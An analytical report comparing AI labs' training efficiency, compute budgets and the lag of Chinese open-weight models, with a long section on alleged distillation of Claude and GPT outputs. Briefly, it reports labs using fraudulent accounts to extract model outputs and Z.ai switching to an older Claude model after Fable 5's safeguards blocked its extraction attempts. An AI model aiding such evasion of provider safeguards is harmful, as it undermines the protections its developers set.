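Epoch AI based one of its estimates of yearly progress, 2- to 5-fold, on a comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-3 (2020) and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b (August 2025). Both took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so compute doesn't explain why gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU.

Epoch AI converted the difference in scores into an efficiency factor using the rise in MMLU scores with pre-training compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. The yearly gain compounds to between 40-fold and 4,000-fold over a little more than five years, so the total gain is uncertain by a factor of 100 even with equal compute and a single lab.

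Some of the gain may reflect preparation for the test. MMLU came out a few months after GPT-3, so OpenAI couldn't have prepared GPT-3 for it, but by 2025 developers had known the test for years.

Two models with equal compute can thus perform very differently if their recipes are five years apart. Comparing rival labs therefore requires models of about the same age, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the larger counterpart of gpt-oss-20b, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. OpenAI published enough about gpt-oss-120b for Epoch AI to label its compute estimate of 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP "confident". Less than two weeks before that model's release, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3-235B that used an estimated 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba's model scores 145.8 on the index and OpenAI's scores 140.8.

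Leading closed labs have rarely released models of known compute, and when OpenAI did, its recipe looked no better than a Chinese rival's. However, the 90% ranges of the two scores overlap, and OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away. The comparison limits how good the released recipe could be, but that recipe may be much worse than the one OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out the same week.

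### The open-weight models of 2026

By 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies. The best-documented are DeepSeek's V4 series and Moonshot AI's Kimi models. The technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Kimi K2* (2025) give the number of active parameters and the amount of pre-training text, which is enough to estimate training compute with the usual formula. Moonshot trained K2's successor, described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), on about 15 trillion more tokens.

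| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | about 30 trillion | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| K2-Horizon (largest model) | 23.6 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |

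These totals leave out reinforcement learning and the compute used to generate synthetic text, which can be large. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pre-training tokens are synthetic.

Epoch AI's table lists index scores of 146.6 for GLM-5 and 149.9 for GLM-5.1, both from the Chinese company Z.ai, but no compute figures for either. Their predecessor, GLM-4.7, used an estimated 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 144.6.

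Comparisons with such a model lead to very different conclusions about different closed labs. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, less than two points below GPT-5, with about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated compute. It scores slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, which scores 147.4 and used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 86 times as much as K2.5. If the figure for Grok 4 is roughly right, xAI had no hidden advantage. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

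DeepSeek-V4-Pro allows a comparison with its closed contemporaries. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, and estimates that it trails the frontier by three to six months. On the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, the frontier's yearly gain is equivalent to a 26-fold rise in effective compute, so a lag of three to six months is worth a factor of about 2.3 to 5.1. The hidden advantage then depends on how much compute the leading closed model used:

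| If the closed leader used | Its recipe's efficiency relative to V4-Pro's |
|---|---|
| 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.2 to 5 times |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.7 to 1.7 times |
| 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.2 to 0.5 times |

All three compute figures are plausible. Sam McCandlish has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less, but this rules out very little of the range. An outsider can be fairly confident that the leaders' recipes are not 50 times as efficient as DeepSeek's, but can't tell whether they are better or worse. The frontier rose faster in 2026 than the 26-fold rate implies, which would make each of these ratios somewhat higher.

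Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came closer to the leaders. The abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 104 billion active parameters but no token count, and reports that the model still trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each 10 trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so K3 would need less than half as much text as V4-Pro to match its compute.

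According to the abstract, K3 also improved on K2's scaling efficiency by a factor of about 2.5. The two models came out roughly a year apart, so this gain is below most estimates of the yearly trend, though Moonshot's figure seems to describe pre-training and leave out most post-training gains. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2. Even if Moonshot had trained K3 on no more text than K2, added compute would account for 56% of K3's gain in effective compute, measured in logarithms. With 30 trillion tokens, the share would be 67%. Moonshot therefore probably narrowed the gap in large part by training a bigger model.

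Moonshot seems to agree. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argues that open developers have improved their post-training while most of their models stayed near a trillion parameters, and that they will fall further behind the best closed models unless they scale up pre-training too.

The pattern of strengths and weaknesses fits this view. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash could match the larger V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when given more time to think, but remained behind on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks, where a model has to work through many steps on its own. K2-Horizon's largest model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on a test of using software tools, but its developers identify expert-level science as its main weakness. Post-training can apparently make up for a shortage of pre-training compute much better in some skills than in others.

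### How far behind open models are

Most measurements put the lag of open models at three to ten months. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months, or about 7 ECI points, in October 2025, and four months, or 8 points, in 2026. Comparing the two averages in points could badly misrepresent the trend, because the points are not the same size. In 2025, 7 points was similar to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the May 2026 table, after Epoch AI had refitted the index, those two models are less than 3 points apart.

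The lag in months depends on the counting method. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) takes an open model, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high on Artificial Analysis's index, and counts the months between them. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. This method tends to give short lags, and it doesn't show how far ahead the leader is.

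The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4–6 months on the nine public ones but 8–10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. At the 26-fold yearly rate, a five-month lag corresponds to about 4 times the effective compute and a nine-month lag to about 12 times. If the private tests are more accurate, the upper limit on a closed lab's hidden advantage is three times the limit calculated from the public tests.

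SemiAnalysis thinks it is a mistake to measure the gap between open and closed models with the same benchmarks for every year. Its report *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras, and uses different tests for each. At the start of an era, a closed lab jumps ahead with a new method, then its rivals work out what it did and catch up. In each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model.

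Moonshot's own results show how much the era of a test matters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, compares the model with its rivals on dozens of benchmarks. GPQA Diamond, the science test, dates from before the reasoning models. The other three in this selection test longer programming work:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
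| GPQA Diamond | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 67.3 |
| SWE Marathon | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |

On the older test, all four models score within three points of each other, so a bounding argument based on that test would imply that the closed labs have almost no secrets left. On DeepSWE, however, GLM-5.2 is more than 20 points behind both closed models. K3 keeps up on the newer tests too, although Moonshot ran some of the evaluations itself and used different supporting software for different models. On at least one benchmark, requests that Fable 5 refused went to a weaker Claude model, which may have lowered Fable 5's score. Moonshot also concedes that K3 is noticeably behind both closed leaders in user experience.

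The catch-up times of Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of an era, not how far they trail the current leader. An open model can do this quickly because the closed model was an early attempt, and the lab that built it has since moved on. The benchmarks also reflect what the analysts call a mix of personal taste and popularity. Still, the cycle they describe matches what happened after o1. Right after a closed lab introduces a new kind of training, there may be few test scores that show its advantage.

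In July 2026, the Interconnects newsletter article *Kimi K3* judged that K3 had cut the open models' lag from 6–9 months to about 3–5. It attributed part of the Chinese labs' efficiency to being behind, since catching up is cheaper than inventing the next method. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so comparing K3 with Fable 5 no longer shows how far K3 is behind the frontier.

Nonstandard tests can show a much wider gap. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) had models play the board game Risk under a time limit. Moonshot's Kimi did about as well as GPT-4.1 and somewhat worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released 10 to 13 months before Kimi K2.6. But on Epoch AI's index, K2.6 is 14 points above GPT-4.1 and 5 above Gemini 2.5 Pro. The time limit may explain much of the difference, because it penalizes models that think for a long time. In the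 same game, GPT-5.1 did better than OpenAI's newer models.

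## Capability borrowed from a rival's model

An open model is a less reliable basis for comparison if its developer trained it on a closed model's outputs. The published figures don't show how much of its score came from those outputs.

### How one model learns from another

In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain much more information than the one token the teacher picks. A closed lab's customers normally get only the text, so a rival has to use a cruder method. For a mathematics problem, it might request a full solution from the teacher and add it to the student's training data only if the final answer is correct. This gives the student good solutions to learn from, which it would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

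In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, calls distillation a kind of synthetic data. A teacher model can also clean up existing text or grade the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The teacher's reasoning traces, the working it writes before answering, are especially valuable. Lambert thinks Google probably began hiding Gemini's traces because it feared distillation.

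A teacher model can influence a new model indirectly. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model's outputs to train a small program that converts PDFs to text, then trains a new language model on the converted documents. It is unclear whether the new language model counts as distilled from GPT.

### Charging the student for the teacher

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, generate its outputs and train the student. Compute figures usually cover only the student's training. Generating the outputs often takes little compute. At two operations per parameter per token, a teacher with 200 billion active parameters needs 4 × 10^22 FLOP to write 100 billion tokens. Training the teacher may have taken thousands of times as much.

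Suppose a follower trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and an ordinary recipe without a teacher would need 12 × 10^24 to do as well. The teacher took 100 × 10^24 FLOP. The follower's efficiency then depends on how much of the teacher's compute one charges to it (generation is small enough to ignore):

| Share of teacher's compute charged | Follower's total | Efficiency relative to the ordinary recipe |
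|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 times |
| 3% | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 times |
| 9% | 12 × 10^24 FLOP | the same |
| All | 103 × 10^24 FLOP | about one-ninth |

No share is the correct one, because the teacher's developer would have trained it anyway. A better approach is to ask how good the follower's model would have been without the teacher. Suppose the follower retrained its model without the borrowed outputs, and it matched an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The follower's own recipe would then be 1.7 times as efficient as the ordinary one, and the teacher would account for the remaining factor of 2.4, or 63% of the apparent advantage on a log scale. But outsiders can't run that experiment, because the follower's recipe is private.

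### How much compute distillation saves

DeepSeek provided some of the best public evidence by distilling its own reasoning model, R1, into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. It used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME and MATH, which are sets of competition mathematics problems, and on the science test GPQA Diamond:

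| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation seems to cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH but only several-fold on GPQA. The smallest model still gets 84% on MATH, while its GPQA score is not far above the 25% that guessing would give. One likely reason is that a small model can learn how to work through a problem more easily than it can store the scientific knowledge that GPQA requires. MATH is also nearly too easy for R1, which makes the models look closer than they are.

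A saving measured on one test therefore can't be assumed to apply to the model's other abilities. To estimate the saving across broader abilities, Epoch AI uses Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, and so about a sixth of the training compute. Epoch treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because Ai2 also improved Olmo 3 in other ways. The saving also excludes the compute used to generate the synthetic data, which according to Interconnects was millions of GPU-hours.

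OpenAI's "mini" models offer a rougher comparison. Their speed suggests they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. However, the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks, often those that test knowledge.

From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It doubts that a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range. Distilled models may also be tuned to particular benchmarks, which exaggerates the saving. Leading labs can also withhold their best models from the public. Distillation helps less with reinforcement learning, because Lambert points out that most of the compute there goes into generating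 the model's own attempts, and that another model's attempts can't replace them.

A several-fold saving is still large enough to matter when comparing labs. When R1 matched o1, DeepSeek appeared to be ahead of the efficiency trend by about that much. If distillation from a rival supplied the saving, DeepSeek's own methods might have been no better than average.

A student model can surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to Anthropic distilling Sonnet well from Opus. A lab copying its rivals can also combine several teachers with its own reinforcement learning. But researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's outputs makes the student worse.

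### The accusations of 2026

In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling American models, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the committee. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By June, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

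The quantities in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) are much larger. The periods differ, so the last column converts them to approximate daily rates:

| Company | February report | September report | Period of September count | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
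| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | | |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude.

An exchange with Claude isn't necessarily a training example. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected, and Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers. Alibaba also allegedly used Claude to help build its training infrastructure, and a count of training tokens would not include that help.

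Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax in the February figures. That is enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, since the comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but the same conversion gives 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not far below the 4 billion that DeepSeek used to distill R1 into Qwen. DeepSeek's alleged total for two weeks in July was 80 times its total in the February figures.

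Also in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens since late 2024. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

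Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025. V3 and R1 first came out before any of the listed Claude models, so those Claude models could have helped train only later versions.

### What is documented and what is disputed

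Some labs are known to have distilled other labs' models. Interconnects reports that when Elon Musk was asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly". Ai2 distills its Olmo models from both open and closed models. Much of the post-training data that Nvidia publishes for Nemotron comes from Chinese open-weight models, so US companies also borrow from Chinese ones.

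The case against the Chinese companies relies mostly on evidence that outsiders can't check, because only the accusers hold it. Anthropic can count the requests it received, and it traced accounts to particular labs through internet addresses, shared payment methods and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is reasonable evidence of who sent the requests. Anthropic also alleges that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but the request counts alone can't show that.

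The effect on the finished models is the least certain part. In February, Anthropic attributed the Chinese labs' rapid advances "in significant part" to American models. In September, it reported that its own experiments found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the labs collected. It gave no figures for those gains, and the federal advisory doesn't measure the effect either. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, which would look less effective if Chinese labs had caught up by themselves.

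China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Alibaba, one of the accused companies, had not answered a request for comment when the state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The ministry's point about common practice is fair, but it doesn't address whether the companies used fraudulent accounts or how much distillation improved their models.

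Other analysts credit efficiency. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group argues in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that scarce chips pushed Chinese labs to find algorithms that make attention about ten times simpler to compute. Attention is only part of a model's computation, so this doesn't cut the compute for training as a whole tenfold. A lab could also combine these algorithms with a rival's outputs. Lambert thinks Chinese labs are probably slightly more efficient out of necessity. In February he did not consider distillation crucial to their post-training, but he was writing before September's much larger figures.

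### Telling distillation from independent progress

A lab's published account of its training gives the most direct evidence of whether it borrowed capability from a rival's model. DeepSeek says it trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, with reinforcement learning alone. The model's AIME score rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps, which took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, according to Epoch AI. This is good evidence that DeepSeek could produce strong reasoning without copying another model's solutions during reinforcement learning. It doesn't rule out text from a rival's model in the base model's training data, which DeepSeek hasn't published.

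Without the data, people look for traces of distillation in a model's outputs. One technique compares the words and phrases that each model overuses and builds a family tree from the similarities. The results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight they deserve. AI-written text is all over the web, so a model can come to overuse the same words as another without deliberate distillation.

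If a student model had abilities that its teacher lacks, that would suggest it learned something independently. The federal agencies allege that Moonshot used significant amounts of Claude Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3. Yet in Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Fable 5 by 7 points on the programming test SWE Marathon. Fable 5's output alone can't explain that lead, but K3 might also have been trained on other models' output, and Moonshot didn't test every model under the same conditions.

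ByteDance could serve as a comparison case because its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023, accepting slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro is inefficient for its training compute, as one would expect if distillation explains much of the other Chinese labs' efficiency. But it thinks the same of Grok 3 and Grok 4, whose developer did distill. ByteDance can also draw data from its own apps. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that labs inside big technology companies need distillation less for that reason, though Anthropic has since made its largest distillation accusation against one of them, Alibaba.

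A lab's results after it loses access to a rival's model would be more informative, but so far the labs seem to have found replacements. Anthropic reports that Z.ai gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable 5 because of its safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and another US lab's best model. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. That is within the range of 4 to 14 months since 2023. Ahmed cites export controls and immature chips as well as the crackdown on distillation, so even a longer lag wouldn't show how much losing access mattered.

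The result of such a test would also depend on its timing. Interconnects relays the investor Kevin Xu's argument that labs relying on distillation never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. If he is right, cutting them off might widen the gap at first and narrow it later, once they had learned those techniques themselves.

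## Comparing the labs' total resources

A lab that copies a rival's methods or trains on the rival's outputs avoids much of the work of finding out what to train. That work takes most of a leading lab's research compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took only 10–23% of research compute spending at the three companies they could examine.

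The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Suppose two labs spend the same on final training runs, but Lab A has ten times as much research compute and uses it to find a recipe that is three times as efficient. Someone comparing the two models, directly or with a regression, would attribute the whole threefold lead to algorithms and data. But if Lab B could have found the same recipe with Lab A's chips, the lead originally came from a difference in compute.

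### Experiments and final runs

MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) disclosed their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The figure for OpenAI comes from press reports about documents it showed to investors. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about three months later, and estimated what those models' final runs cost:

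cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilization) × price of chip time

They assumed that pre-training runs at 15–35% of the chips' peak speed and that each chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 per hour, so a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP could cost from $3.6 million to $17 million. To carry this uncertainty into the totals, they ran a simulation that drew a percentage of peak speed and a price at random 50,000 times. Each draw applied the same values to all of a company's models, because with separate values the errors would have partly canceled out and made the totals look more precise than they are.

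| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on research compute overall. Comparing only final runs therefore understates the difference in their resources by more than half.

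The shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, though this is a lower limit because the total still includes research on video. For reinforcement learning, the article gives a utilization range of 5–20% in one place and 1–10% in another, and the lower range would at least double the estimated cost of that stage. OpenAI's total is also uncertain because the company spread its research compute costs over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. If it was three years, the total rises to $6 billion and the share for final runs falls to 8%.

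A dollar spent on experiments also buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training, because chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix a failed job. If experiments ran at half the utilization of final runs, OpenAI's final runs would have accounted for about 18% of the operations.

Denain and Wu expected companies trailing the frontier to devote a larger share to final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

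### How much compute a discovery needs

Estimating how much of a lab's better recipe comes from its research compute requires knowing how much compute discoveries take. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 published pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, it added up the compute for every experiment in the original paper.

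Many of the 36 innovations needed surprisingly little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, about 1/80,000 of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. Nine innovations needed a negligible number of operations, usually because they performed the same calculation more efficiently and researchers didn't have to train a model to test them. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method that spreads a model's training over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

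About half of the innovations would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. On that view, a lab's larger supply of chips contributes little to its better algorithms.

But the study counts only successful experiments in published papers. It leaves out failed ideas, later tests at larger scale, post-training and everything the closed labs did not publish. Barnett therefore describes the totals as a lower limit on the compute that researchers used, though they might have needed less.

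The compute required also rose 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount of it. If that continues, a typical one will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028, which would cost about $1.9 million at 30% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. MiniMax's budget outside final runs would pay for nearly 60 such projects a year, and OpenAI's for 2024 would pay for about 2,400. A small lab could afford any one of these discoveries, but far fewer failed attempts than a large lab could.

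### Chips and spending at the leading labs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five US developers were using for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic counts as two.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
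|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centers could draw 1.9 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending came to 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the figure in the table. Anthropic's figure relies on an OpenAI memo that estimated Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Google's and Meta's totals are hard to interpret because the parent companies also use their chips for other purposes. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google owned roughly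 five million H100-equivalents but allocates about half of its machine learning compute to its cloud business.

The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is larger in spending than in computing capacity. Anthropic had 68% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, but its spending on cloud compute over the year was 42% of OpenAI's ($6.8 billion against $16.3 billion). One possible reason is that Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year. Another is that it uses many Amazon and Google chips, which may be cheaper than Nvidia's.

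The comparison is harder because both labs also use compute to serve customers. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion, or 60% of its compute spending, on training and research and $2.7 billion on customers. Applying these shares to the chip counts gives OpenAI about 1.2 times Anthropic's research compute, but applying them to the dollar figures gives it twice Anthropic's. OpenAI's total also probably leaves out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products, while Anthropic's total includes similar use by its cloud partners.

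Both companies' spending has since grown rapidly. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the 2025 figure. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023.

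### Anthropic's share-sale filing

Anthropic disclosed more detail in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the company's compute bill for the first half of the year at $8.9 billion, less than a third of which went to serving customers. If more than half went to research, Anthropic spent more on research compute in those six months than in all of 2025.

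The figures for later in the year are a poorer guide to how many chips the company had. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) report in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that compute costs rose 77% in the third quarter, when the company spent $5 billion on short-term capacity at well above its long-term prices. If that capacity cost twice the usual price, the $10 billion the company spent on compute that quarter bought only as much as $7.5 billion normally would.

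Strauss and O'Reilly criticize the filing for omitting how many tokens Anthropic processes, how much it pays each cloud company, and how much of its contracted capacity is already in use. Without that last figure, the largest numbers are nearly useless for explaining current models. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and Downing, who puts chip contracts at $800 billion, describe capacity that Anthropic will mostly use in future years.

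Accounting changes will also make it harder to compare one year with the next, because the same chips can appear in Anthropic's accounts in different ways. Anthropic used to record cloud services as an expense when the capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and accounts for these leases more like investments.

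### The gap between the United States and China

Recent estimates of the American advantage in compute range from about seven times (Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*) to about nine times (Parrack 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*). Wang also estimates that America leads by six to nine months in capability.

China's total depends on whether we count only the chips its companies own or all the chips they can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts smuggled chips and cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent. It estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or an eighth of the world's supply.

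These are national totals, so they don't show how much compute each Chinese developer has. The five US developers in Epoch AI's table together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole of China. That would be ten times as much as the five largest Chinese developers used if they had 22% of their country's supply, and 4.4 times as much if they had half. The gap between individual companies can be much wider. Anthropic, for example, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

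Rented capacity can also disappear quickly. On November 16, 2026, the US announced rules to stop overseas data centers from using advanced chips to provide computing power to companies headquartered in China (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). The same month, users of DeepSeek's free service reported new limits that seemed intended to save computing power.

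However, other companies can run a Chinese developer's open-weight models without using the developer's chips. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps these models spread. A Chinese lab whose customers run its models on other companies' chips may have more of its own compute left for research than a US lab with the same number of chips.

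Operations per second also don't fully describe a chip. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Running agents and reinforcement learning both depend heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Nvidia's H800, which it designed for China, has the same peak speed as the H100 but worse memory and slower connections, so Denain and Wu assumed a lower utilization for it. Blablová and Rahman find in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that domestic chips are improving but that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia.

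### Can a lab overcome a tenfold disadvantage?

In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't fully catch up by becoming more efficient. Such a lab can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Ho asks whether each approach helps this lab more than it helps the leaders, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

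A shortage of chips may encourage a lab to try risky, unusual ideas that would save a lot of compute, and DeepSeek has produced several important methods. But a richer lab can test more ideas, and it benefits more from methods that work better at larger scale. It can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho thinks richer labs probably innovate faster, and notes that OpenAI and Google developed the transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

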